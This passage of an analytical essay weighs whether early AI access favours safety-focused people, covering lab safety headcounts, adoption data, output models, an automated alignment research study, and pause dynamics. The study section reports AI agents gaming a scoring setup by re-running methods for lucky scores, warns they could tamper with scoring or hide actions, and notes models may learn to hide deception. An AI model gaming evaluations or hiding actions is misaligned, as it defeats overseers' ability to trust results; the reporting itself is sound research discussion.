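Field's industry group includes anyone in a machine-learning job, so it reveals little about the staff of the few leading companies. Counts of safety jobs at those companies are more informative. When the companies declined to give figures, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 people out of more than 11,000, or at most 3.4 percent, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of the column. Of the 373, 119 worked at Anthropic.

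Glass.ai may have counted too many people, because it included holders of vague titles such as "member of technical staff", people who report software flaws for a reward, and fellows on temporary contracts. It may also have counted too few, because it had access only to public information. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none offered a better figure. Anthropic also said that safety work was part of all its key teams.

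Safety workers' share of total headcount also understates their share among the people who build the models, because the total includes sales staff and lawyers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that sales and related jobs grew from 17 to 31 percent of open positions at Anthropic in a year, and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. If only half of the 11,000 were technical staff and all 373 safety workers were among them, the share would be 6.8 percent. Job counts are also an imperfect measure of people's aims. Some engineers joined to make AI safer but work on ordinary products, and some people in safety roles may just have wanted a good job.

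The same numbers support the premise better when compared with the size of the whole safety field. If about 1,100 people worldwide work full time on AI safety, the 373 at the four companies would be about a third of them. The four companies employ far less than a third of the world's AI researchers and engineers, so people who work on safety are probably much more concentrated at the leading companies than AI researchers in general are. The comparison is rough because the two counts come from different years and define safety work differently, but even a large error would leave some over-representation. The percentages above are still small because the whole field of AI safety is tiny.

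The resources a company devotes to safety are another possible measure. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that Anthropic devotes between 6 and 12 percent of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the task. But a company might monitor what AI systems do simply to protect its own systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for the public to follow, none of which is a count of safety staff: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

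Most observers think the frontier developers differ a good deal, although the discussion so far treats them as one group. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) sets out how people in AI safety generally rank developers by the resources they devote to making AI go well, though this ranking is a common belief rather than a measurement. Anthropic comes first, followed by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the newer company Thinking Machines, then Mistral, Meta and xAI, and finally the Chinese developers Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba.

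Some evidence from inside the companies supports part of the premise. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that people there understand the stakes well, whereas many at OpenAI have not deeply absorbed them. TechSpot reports that he also said senior employees were more worried than others, which would support the premise because senior staff have more influence over what a company does. However, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, published on thezvi, reports that concern at Anthropic is strongest among technical staff and that much of the rest of the company does not share it.

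Concern at OpenAI may be wider than its reputation suggests. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, report that the company is split, with workers siding politically with Anthropic, their main competitor. Of the 1,134 people who had signed the staff letter on pacing AI by 28 July 2026, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). People can support a rival's politics or sign a letter for many reasons, and those who did neither may care just as much.

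Testimony also has a selection problem, because the people who speak most freely have often just left their companies. thezvi notes that interviews on extinction risk by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, leaned towards former employees, since companies discourage current ones from talking. Coxon had already resigned. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* recounts that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and publicly criticised the company's culture. These former employees' accounts are informative about what they saw, but the people giving them may be more worried than the colleagues who stayed.

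For technical staff, the premise has moderate support. People who work on AI safety are more concentrated at the frontier developers than in the field at large, and Anthropic probably has the most, but they are still a minority there. Treating a company's whole technical staff as safety-focused assumes that most of them share the aims of its safety teams.

### Early users outside the companies

The first people to use a new model work for the company that made it. Scripps News reports that Claude now plays some part in 90 percent of Anthropic's research and development. The best figures on who uses AI first outside these companies cover age, income and education.

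Stanford University's *Younger, wealthier households are pulling ahead on AI’s benefits* describes work by Michael Blank, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang, who analysed the browsing history of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. By the end of that period 16 percent of the households had used ChatGPT at least once. Younger and richer households started sooner and were more likely to keep using it, and the gap widened over time. Bailey (2026), in *Who Benefits From AI?*, brings together newer figures from the US Census Bureau and other sources, which show similar differences now that AI is far more common:

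| What the figure measures | Higher use | Lower use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households that had used ChatGPT by late 2024 | 24% (head aged 34 or under) | 11% (older head) | Stanford University |
| US adults who used AI in the last two months | 77% (household income of $150,000 or more) | 42% (under $25,000) | Bailey |
| US adults, AI use by education | 75% (bachelor's degree) | 33% (no high school diploma) | Bailey |
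| US adults who have used AI | 62% (men) | 53% (women) | Bailey |
| US and UK workers who use AI daily | Over 60% (high earners) | 16% (lower earners) | Bailey |

The largest companies lead in adopting AI. Bailey also cites a jump in new AI-related businesses in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, so some small organisations started early too.

None of these categories records whether someone cares about AI risk, so a defender of the premise has to reason from what safety-focused people are like. They may well adopt AI earlier than the average adult, since many are probably graduates with good incomes whose work makes them curious about new models. They may not be ahead of the professionals they compete with for money and influence, such as bankers, lawyers and advertising executives, who are also well-paid graduates.

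Firm size, however, suggests that organisations working on AI risk will adopt AI later than others. These charities and research groups are mostly small, while the companies that adopt AI fastest are large. A group of twenty people who test models for a living could easily be ahead of a bank with 50,000 employees, but the general pattern gives no reason to expect it. Government bodies may not be early adopters either, because their staff may have the motive to use AI early but also have to follow rules on security and purchasing.

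Even without knowing how many safety-focused people use AI, one can work out how over-represented they could possibly be. Their share of users divided by their share of the population equals their own rate of use divided by everyone's rate:

over-representation = *a* / *A*

Here *a* is the share of safety-focused people who use AI, and *A* is the share of the whole population who do. Since *a* cannot exceed 100 percent, the ratio cannot exceed 1/*A*, which shrinks as a tool becomes more common.

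In late 2024, 16 percent of American households had used ChatGPT, so the rate of use among safety-focused people could be at most about 6 times the general rate. The Census figures for men and women imply that roughly 57 percent of adults have now used AI, which lowers that limit to about 1.7 times. If safety-focused people use AI at the rate of the richest households, 77 percent, their rate is only about 1.3 times the general one. Ordinary AI use can therefore no longer give them much of a head start.

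Safety-focused users could make up a larger share of the people using paid and restricted tools. About one in eighteen of ChatGPT's weekly users pays for it, so if every safety-focused user paid, they would be eighteen times as common among subscribers as among users in general. But subscribers have to be able to afford the fee, and developers choose which partners get restricted previews, often for commercial reasons. A developer could choose safety researchers first, but their advantage would then come from its access policy rather than from their enthusiasm.

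Gaps between groups of users may also close quickly. Google research cited by Bailey found that a single training session tripled daily AI use among British women. This suggests that some of early users' lead comes from habit and confidence, which others can gain without a new model.

The premise is thus best supported for the heads of specialised AI companies, has some support for technical staff, and remains an assumption for outside users. Its defenders could base their case on builders alone, but then the advantage that a pause might waste would belong to a handful of companies.

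## What early AI gives to safety-focused people and to everyone else

Getting AI early helps safety-focused people only if it increases their productivity, wealth or influence more than everyone else's. How much they could gain by adopting AI sooner can mostly be calculated.

### The limits of an adoption lead

Suppose safety-focused people are 2 percent of a workforce, 80 percent of them use AI, 40 percent of the other workers do, and AI doubles a user's output. Out of every 100 workers, the 2 safety-focused workers produce 3.6 units of output instead of 2, while the other 98 produce 137.2 instead of 98. The safety-focused share of output rises from 2 percent to 2.56 percent, a relative advantage of 1.28.

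| AI multiplies a user's output by | Others who use AI | Output of the safety-focused | Output of the others | Safety-focused share | Relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 3.6 | 137.2 | 2.56% | 1.28 |
| 10 | 40% | 16.4 | 450.8 | 3.51% | 1.76 |
| 2 | 80% | 3.6 | 176.4 | 2.00% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 80% | 16.4 | 803.6 | 2.00% | 1.00 |

The relative advantage in this example can never exceed 1.96, however powerful AI becomes. As uplift grows, people without AI contribute a smaller share of total output, so a group's share of output approaches its share of AI users. In this example, 1.6 of every 40.8 users are safety-focused, or 3.92 percent. Once the others adopt AI at the same rate, the advantage disappears at any level of uplift.

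Everyone else also gains far more in absolute terms, adding 39.2 units of output in the top row while the safety-focused group adds 1.6. If just over 4 percent of everyone else's extra output goes into something dangerous, that amount equals the safety-focused group's entire gain. The safety-focused group's share of output can therefore rise even as the balance between protective and dangerous work gets worse.

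The table assumes that AI helps every user equally, so its results depend heavily on whether AI speeds up safety work as much as other work. If safety-focused users become only 1.5 times as productive while other users double their output, the safety-focused group's share stays at exactly 2 percent. A group that is twice as likely to use AI increases its share only if AI raises its users' output by more than half as much as it raises other users' output.

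### Automated research on alignment

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models can give alignment researchers the same kind of help they already give people developing new models. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Another version has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

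The study covers ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models. They include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. For each one, five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. Four other agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Each of the five proposed a way of training the behaviour out of a small, freely available model, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
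3. A monitoring model read the code. It rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used the test data.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and all five agents saw the result before trying again.

A method's score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closes. Raising a model from 60 to 90 points out of 100, for example, closes 75 percent of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each behaviour using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if there was any test it didn't improve. They also excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

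The agents made progress on all ten behaviours, and Anthropic reports that they closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. For every behaviour, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had not been told about. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents worked towards a single test, their gains did not generalise, so the results depend on people having already built several good tests for each behaviour.

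For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising their own methods. They had 2.5 years of experience on average, and all had written a paper on at least one of the behaviours. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers each had to submit an idea without testing it, whereas the agents could learn from every failure. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it probably includes some luck. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. That may be due more to the difficulty of designing a training method without running it than to any weakness in the researchers.

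Anthropic's most striking result is on deception, where the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers closed 20 percent. These figures also need to be compared with care, because the 20 percent is an average over six researchers' proposals, while the 85 percent is the average for the agents' best methods across several runs. Anthropic adds that Claude's best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead.

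The clearest benefit is cheap trial and error. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960, not counting the chips. At the study's rate of $150 an hour, eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, although both could draw on the same published human research.

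A smaller experiment came closer to real model development. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct the same ten behaviours in an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its normal alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent reached a score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But the test covered only the behaviours the agent was working on, so it cannot show that the agent's training could replace Anthropic's.

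A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by re-running an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or hide its actions.

### Whether other research gains more

Anthropic has published much more about how AI speeds up its work as a whole. It rates tasks in its AI research and development on a six-level scale, based on how much of the work Claude does. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. At the level below, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Together the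 two levels cover more than 90 percent of the work, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude did none of the work with full autonomy.

These figures describe who does the work but reveal little about how much faster it goes, and estimates of the speedup vary widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

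METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gives reason to discount such polls. It found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to questions of this kind. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic was saying AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. Globaia gives a figure of about double from METR's later examination of the company, but only second-hand. The doubling in the workforce example is therefore roughly right for the heaviest users of AI, and probably too high for most others.

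None of these estimates separates safety teams from other teams. The only published comparison concerns computing power. In one week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research and development, but about 12 percent of the computing power for the part that AI carried out. This could mean that safety researchers have handed over work to AI faster than their colleagues. But if much of the safety work done by AI is monitoring, as Ghaffary suggests in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, the higher figure may just reflect the computing power needed to watch the company's 30,000 or so agents. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power.

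When a task has a clear score, AI seems to do well whatever the purpose. Anthropic has compared agents with skilled people on other research tasks too:

| Task | Purpose | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce deception in a small model | Safety | Closed 85% of the gap | Closed 20% on average, without trial runs |
| Use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one | Safety | Closed 97% of the gap in 800 agent-hours | Closed 23%; two researchers over about a week |
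| Make code that trains a small model run faster | Capability | About 52 times faster | 4 times faster in four to eight hours |

The comparisons are loose, and the method for supervising a stronger model did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Still, the comparisons don't suggest that AI is inherently worse at safety research. If safety research falls behind, the more likely reason is that fewer of its tasks can be scored clearly.

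*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways for companies to track how far AI has taken over AI research, and argues that safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure. An agent improves a method by trying many versions and keeping whichever scores best. That works well for making code run faster, because running time is exactly what the developer wants to improve. A better score on a deception test may mean that the model has become more honest or only that it has become better at hiding its deception, and running more trials will not show which.

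Chan and colleagues present this as a risk that no data yet confirm. They say nobody knows whether productivity has risen as much in safety teams as elsewhere, and recommend that companies find out through staff surveys and tests. They add that protection might benefit more if AI forecasting turns out to be easier to automate than the design of dangerous weapons, because defenders could then be better prepared for any weapons that are developed.

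*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that important alignment tasks are too vague for people to check reliably, so automated research may contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer would then be confident that a dangerous model was safe. In that case, faster safety research could increase risk, because developers would rely on its conclusions sooner.

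Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to this kind of research. They add that some failures may show up only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take far longer than their 30-minute training runs. They expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Even moderate differences in how much of each job has a clear score could cancel an adoption lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes clearly scored tasks ten times faster and leaves everything else unchanged. If such tasks fill 70 percent of a capability researcher's time and 30 percent of a safety researcher's, the capability researcher gets 2.7 times as much done and the safety researcher 1.4 times. In the workforce example, if everyone else gains as much as the capability researcher, the safety-focused group's relative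 advantage would be 0.77, so it would lose ground even though its members are twice as likely to use AI.

Competitors are automating their work too. Tom's Hardware reports that AI generates 75 percent of new code at Google. It also reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax claims its M2.7 model did a large share of its own training research, although nobody outside the company has replicated the benchmarks. A safety-focused developer gains no advantage over its rivals from a coding agent when they have similar ones.

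Anthropic has also released the software behind the alignment study for anyone to use. That gives away some of the relative advantage, but it may still be the better choice, because everyone is safer if a less careful developer uses the software to make its models more honest. But someone could probably also adapt the software to improve capability by giving the agents different tests.

### Money and influence

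Shulman's list of reasons for joining the race included the money that a safety-minded company could later spend on its aims. By June 2026 investors valued Anthropic at almost $1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026), and the company was preparing to go public. That valuation is an estimate of what the shares are worth, not money the company can spend, but money can reach safety work through the company's budget or through gifts from shareholders.

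Anthropic spends most of its budget on things other than safety. If it divided extra spending on research computing as it did in that July week, about $16 would go to other research for every $1 that went to safety. Some of that other research may also make models safer, but most of the company's gain would probably go into more capable models.

Gifts could have a much larger effect because the field they would support is so small. Suppose, using invented proportions, that founders and staff own a fifth of a company worth $1 trillion, that safety-focused people hold half of that share, and that they give half of their holdings to work on AI risk. Their gifts would total $50 billion. Roughly 1,100 people work full time on AI safety, and at $300,000 each they would cost about $330 million a year. The gifts would therefore fund the whole field for 150 years, or for 15 years if the $50 billion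 estimate is ten times too high.

This is probably the best case for the view that early AI favours safety-focused people. Few other groups have such small budgets and so many potential donors who hold shares in AI companies. But a pledge is worth little until the donor can sell the shares, and their price may fall before then. A field of 1,100 people would also struggle to spend billions well at short notice. In the example, $900 billion of the company belongs to investors and staff who may want something else, and owners of rival companies have also gained. Some of these owners may use their wealth to oppose the rules that safety-focused people want. Owning valuable shares may also change what people want, including those who began with safety in mind.

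Leading companies also get a hearing that small charities rarely do, though they don't always get the policies they want. Ghaffary reports that when Amodei called for regulation and a broader slowdown in September 2026, Altman, the heads of Nvidia and Meta, and President Trump all responded within days. Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

A stake in the industry can also make a warning less believable. After Anthropic urged an industry-wide pause in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." Jacob Coxon attracted wide attention when he resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. He had an insider's authority without the same commercial interest, so people who leave AI companies seem to keep some of the influence they gained by building AI.

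Developers also know things that outsiders don't. For example, only Anthropic could have reported how much of its research Claude leads. It plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data similar to what its own employees have. If those evaluators can publish what they find, governments and rival companies can use that knowledge too.

### Early access for defenders

A developer can also decide who gets a powerful model first. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview from April 2026 and used it in Project Glasswing, an effort to find weaknesses in important software before attackers do. Anthropic reports that the model found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first weeks. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives defenders early access to its restricted models.

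Defenders benefit from early AI only as fast as they can act on what they learn. Anthropic says the hard part of cyber defence has already shifted from finding flaws to repairing them quickly enough. Suppose a model finds 10,000 flaws, maintainers repair 100 a day, and attackers get a similar model 60 days later. Maintainers will have repaired 6,000 flaws by then, leaving 4,000 open. A model that found twice as many flaws would not increase the number repaired by then, but repairing 170 a day instead of 100 would fix all 10,000 in time.

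Most defenders who get these models are not safety-focused in the sense used here. A bank may want to stop thieves, and a software company may want to protect its reputation, without either caring much about catastrophe. Giving them early access still brings a protective use of AI forward, as differential technological development recommends. This works because developers choose users by the job they do, so the users don't need to worry about extinction.

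Restrictions can also slow down people with good intentions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, but blocked its responses about security, biology and chemistry and weakened those about building cutting-edge AI. *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* describes Fable 5 as otherwise identical to the restricted Mythos 5. Blocking security responses keeps help from volunteers trying to repair software flaws as well as from criminals looking for them. An independent researcher training a model for an alignment experiment may get worse help than an Anthropic employee.

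Anthropic has long argued that effective safety research needs close contact with the most advanced systems. The alignment study partly supports this. Its main experiments used small public models and an agent that outsiders can pay for, so a university group could have run most of them. But only people with access to Anthropic's unfinished models could have tried to correct an early version of Opus 4.8. Early access therefore gives safety researchers at the leading companies an advantage over researchers elsewhere.

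### Speeding up chosen applications

Access programmes assign a new model to particular uses. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) goes further and proposes developing useful applications early, instead of relying on who happens to adopt AI first. It groups the most promising ones into three clusters:

| Cluster | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Help people see problems coming and judge them well | Forecasting, fact-checking, help with moral and philosophical questions |
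| Coordination-enabling | Help groups reach agreements and keep them | Automated negotiation, checks on treaty compliance, monitoring that protects privacy |
| Risk-targeted | Reduce a particular danger | Automated safety research, better information security, early detection of dangerous pathogens |

Many of these tools become more useful as they spread. A negotiation tool helps two governments only if both trust it. A forecast can help all sides agree on what to prepare for if they all accept it, but not if only one group believes it. Safety-focused people lose their relative advantage when everyone else adopts AI, but they lose nothing if others use better tools for avoiding a war.

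Forethought describes four main ways to develop such tools sooner. Developers can collect specialised data and create tests for the skills they want, since a good test gives automated research a target. The agents in the alignment study, for example, relied on tests that other people had already built. Developers can also build software around an existing model to improve its performance on a particular task, even if the next generation of models will soon make that software unnecessary.

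A third way is to persuade companies and governments to devote more computing power to protective applications. This matters more as AI does more of the research, because the amount of research then depends more on computing power. The last is to remove obstacles that have little to do with AI, such as a confusing interface or an institution unprepared to use the tool. In cyber defence, that could mean paying more people to repair software.

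Markets will eventually produce many of these applications without help. Forethought thinks that outside effort may bring an obviously profitable tool forward by only weeks or months, but a neglected one by many months or even years. Small differences in timing could matter while AI improves quickly. Anthropic says the length of tasks that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that pace, if a defence arrives six months late, models will by then be able to complete tasks nearly three times as long.

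As with other defences, a single group can usually start work on these tools without anyone's permission. Forethought suggests that about 30 percent of the people working on existential risk should focus on them now, and perhaps more than half once the tools become important. Thirty percent of the roughly 1,100 people in AI safety would be about 330.

Some of the tools could do harm. Forethought warns that better coordination could help a small group seize and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could lead to threats and extortion. Commitment tools could also bind humanity to decisions before anyone is wise enough to make them. Forethought also considers whether work on useful applications might speed up AI in general.

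The approach also doesn't change how most of the money and computing power are used. A few hundred people can build a forecasting tool, but they cannot decide how a frontier developer uses its chips. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a policy to influence that decision. It would identify the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed one, the policy would encourage it to move resources into spreading existing AI and building new applications, or into making automated research safer and society more resilient.

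## What a pause does to a developer's lead

Early access to AI is most valuable while others lack it. A pause can let others catch up sooner, and how much sooner depends on who pauses and where the others' progress comes from.

### When one developer stops

A rival that keeps moving at the leader's old pace gains a month on the leader for every month of the pause. If the nearest rival is three months behind, which fits Amodei's estimate for US companies, the leader loses nearly half its lead in a six-week pause. Against a Chinese developer 6 to 12 months behind, it loses 12 to 23 percent of its lead.

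Rivals may not keep up that pace, because they learn partly from the leader, and a leader that has stopped produces nothing new to learn from. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this in a paper on agreements between rival countries to pause AI. The follower's speed is *a* + *δG*, where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the capability gap and *δ* is the fraction of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. As the gap closes, there is less left to learn, so the follower slows down. If the leader halts when the gap is *G*₀, the follower catches up after

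*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*, where *u* = *δG*₀ / *a*

The ratio *u* compares what the follower gets from the leader with what it achieves on its own. The table applies the formula to a follower that starts six months behind.

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left if the follower relies only on its own research | Gap left if it gets 80% of its progress from the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
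| 3 | 50% | 59% |
| 6 | None | 31% |
| 9 | Follower ahead | 12% |
| 12 | Follower ahead | None |

The dependent follower takes twice as long as the other to catch up, but most of that extra time comes at the end. In the first few weeks the two followers gain ground at almost the same rate, so a rival's dependence does little to protect a leader that pauses briefly.

Gan infers the 80 percent figure from a forecasting group's judgment rather than measuring it. The group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Gan calculates how dependent the rival must be for both estimates to be true. A four-month lead implies 94 percent dependence, and an eight-month lead implies 58 percent. An error in the one-year estimate would make these results wrong too.

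During a pause, some followers could close more than a month of the gap each month. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind catches up in only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it, because it has more computing power now than the leader had at the same stage. The largest US companies are probably more like this follower than one that depends on the leader, since several have enormous data centres and strong research teams of their own.

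A paused leader can recover some of the lost time. If its computing power doubles every six months, it has 17 percent more after a six-week halt. A training run that would have taken 90 days could then take about 77, which recovers 13 of the 42 days. This assumes that training speeds up in proportion to the added computing power, which it rarely does. The leader can also keep earning money during the pause. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells.

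### Turning months into capability

The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast AI improves. Clancy (2024) gives a simple way to work out the first from the second in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, which examines whether faster science is worth the added risk of engineered viruses. In an appendix, he argues that new technologies start out expensive, so large organisations get them before small groups do. The atomic bomb project took about a 500th of US economic output at its peak, and only states have ever built nuclear weapons.

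If the number of technological capabilities grows at a yearly rate *g*, and followers get each one *T* years after the leaders, the leaders are ahead by the factor

(1 + *g*)^*T*

Fourfold yearly growth means that 1 + *g* is 4, so a lag of half a year gives a factor of 2.

| Yearly growth | Three-month lag | Six-month lag | Twelve-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.50 |
| 4-fold | 1.41 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
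| 8-fold | 1.68 | 2.83 | 8.00 |

Capabilities have no agreed measure, so these growth rates are only stand-ins. Computing power that doubles every six months grows fourfold a year. Anthropic says the length of task that models can complete doubles about every four months, which is eightfold growth a year.

Clancy uses the factor to argue that faster science makes the world safer. He assumes that large organisations defend and only small ones attack. If a share *s* of new capabilities is safe and a share *o* is offensive, the ratio of defence to offence is (*s*/*o*)(1 + *g*)^*T*, which rises with *g*. Slowing growth from fourfold to 1.5-fold would cut the defenders' advantage from 2 to 1.22, which is a serious objection to a general slowdown.

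However, the ratio doesn't show how much attackers can do in absolute terms. If leaders start with 100 capabilities, a year of fourfold growth gives them 400 and attackers 200, while a year of 1.5-fold growth gives leaders 150 and attackers 122. Attackers are weaker relative to leaders when growth is faster, but they have over 60 percent more capabilities. If one dangerous capability is enough for a catastrophe, the number attackers have may matter more than the ratio. The model also fits banks and criminals better than rival AI companies, because a careless frontier developer is a large organisation and gets new capabilities early.

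Clancy then supposes that AI lets small organisations use a fraction *x* of the newest capabilities at once. If leaders have *A* capabilities and followers would otherwise have *a*, followers now have *a* + *x*(*A* − *a*). Dividing by *A*, and using *a*/*A* = 1/(1 + *g*)^*T*, gives the followers' capabilities as a share of the leaders':

*x* + (1 − *x*) / (1 + *g*)^*T*

The leaders' factor is 1 divided by that share. Clancy's printed formula has "+ 1" where this one has *x*, which must be an error. When *x* is zero, the factor should equal (1 + *g*)^*T*, but when that equals 2, the printed formula gives 0.67, which would put the followers ahead. His conclusion still holds after the correction, since faster growth widens the lead whenever *x* is below 1.

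Under the corrected formula, the factor also can never exceed 1/*x*, however fast AI improves. With a six-month lag and *x* at 50 percent, the leaders' factor is 1.33 at fourfold growth and 1.10 at 1.5-fold growth. Leaders that immediately share half of what they have therefore have much less to lose from a slowdown.

Developers partly control *x* through what they release. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) or selling access to everyone on the first day raises *x*. A pause in releases lowers *x*, so it can widen a developer's lead over the public even as a pause in training narrows its lead over rivals. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic recently suspended public releases of new frontier models and had also postponed full internal use of one such model. Postponing internal use limits how much Anthropic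 itself gains from being first.

### When everyone stops or slows down

If all the leading developers stop at once and keep their word, the capability gaps between them stay the same, but smaller developers and ordinary users can keep catching up. If these followers copy the leaders after a fixed delay of *T* years, a pause of *m* years, up to *T*, reduces the factor by which the leaders are ahead to (1 + *g*)^(*T* − *m*). With a six-month delay and fourfold annual growth, that factor falls from 2 to 1.41 after three months and to 1 after six.

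The gain is temporary for followers who only copy. Leaders produce nothing new during the pause, so six months later these followers run out of new things to copy. After a three-month pause, the leaders' factor stays at 1.41 for another three months, then climbs back to 2 over the next three. Followers who do their own research don't run out in this way, so they keep their gain.

The effect of a general slowdown also depends on what the followers do. Clancy's factor shrinks when growth slows only because he holds the lag fixed in calendar time. That is reasonable if followers need six months to copy a model however long the leaders took to develop it. If followers slow down in the same proportion as leaders, the lag gets longer and the factor doesn't change. At fourfold annual growth, a six-month lag gives a factor of 2. At twofold growth, which is half the speed, the lag becomes twelve months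 and the factor is still 2. At 1.5-fold growth, the lag would have to be about 20 months to give the same factor.

The next table shows how the same six-month lead changes if the leaders slow to half speed. It gives the gap in doublings, so the starting factor of 2 is one doubling.

| How the follower makes progress | Gap that remains | Leaders' factor |
|---|---|---|
| Own research at full speed | None after 12 months | 1, then below 1 |
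| Copies the leaders after six months | 50% | 1.41 |
| Gets 80% from the leaders at first, does the rest itself | Falls towards 37% | Falls towards 1.29 |
| Also slows to half speed | 100% | 2.00 |

The third row uses Gan's equation. Gan shows that a leader that slows down without halting keeps first place if it progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the paper's main example, this takes less than 1 percent of the leader's computing power because the follower does so little research of its own. Against an equally capable rival, the leader could hardly slow down at all.

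Even accurate estimates of today's lags cannot show which row is right, because a follower that stays six months behind looks the same whether it copies the leader or does its own research. The two cases look different only when the leader changes speed. ChinaTalk's cycling comparison implies that Chinese companies would slow down too, but nobody has yet observed such a slowdown over a long pause. Besides the ranges from Amodei and the AI Futures Project, *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* cites an estimate from Hassabis that Chinese models are about six months behind. These are all expert judgments, and the true lag probably differs from task to task.

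The same post proposes a slowdown designed to leave everyone's position almost unchanged. Each developer would wait two extra weeks before its next major release and add two more after each one, up to perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Anyone could check the dates, and the developers could speed up again if an outsider took advantage. The post argues that Chinese companies might accept because they would close their gap faster. That seems to conflict with the aim of leaving positions almost unchanged. A company four releases behind goes from 24 weeks behind to 48 when the time between releases doubles from six weeks to twelve. It narrows the gap only if it slows down less than the leaders do. The plan also limits releases but not training, so developers could keep using better models internally while the public waits.

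### Cheaper training

Followers can also catch up because training a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper as chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

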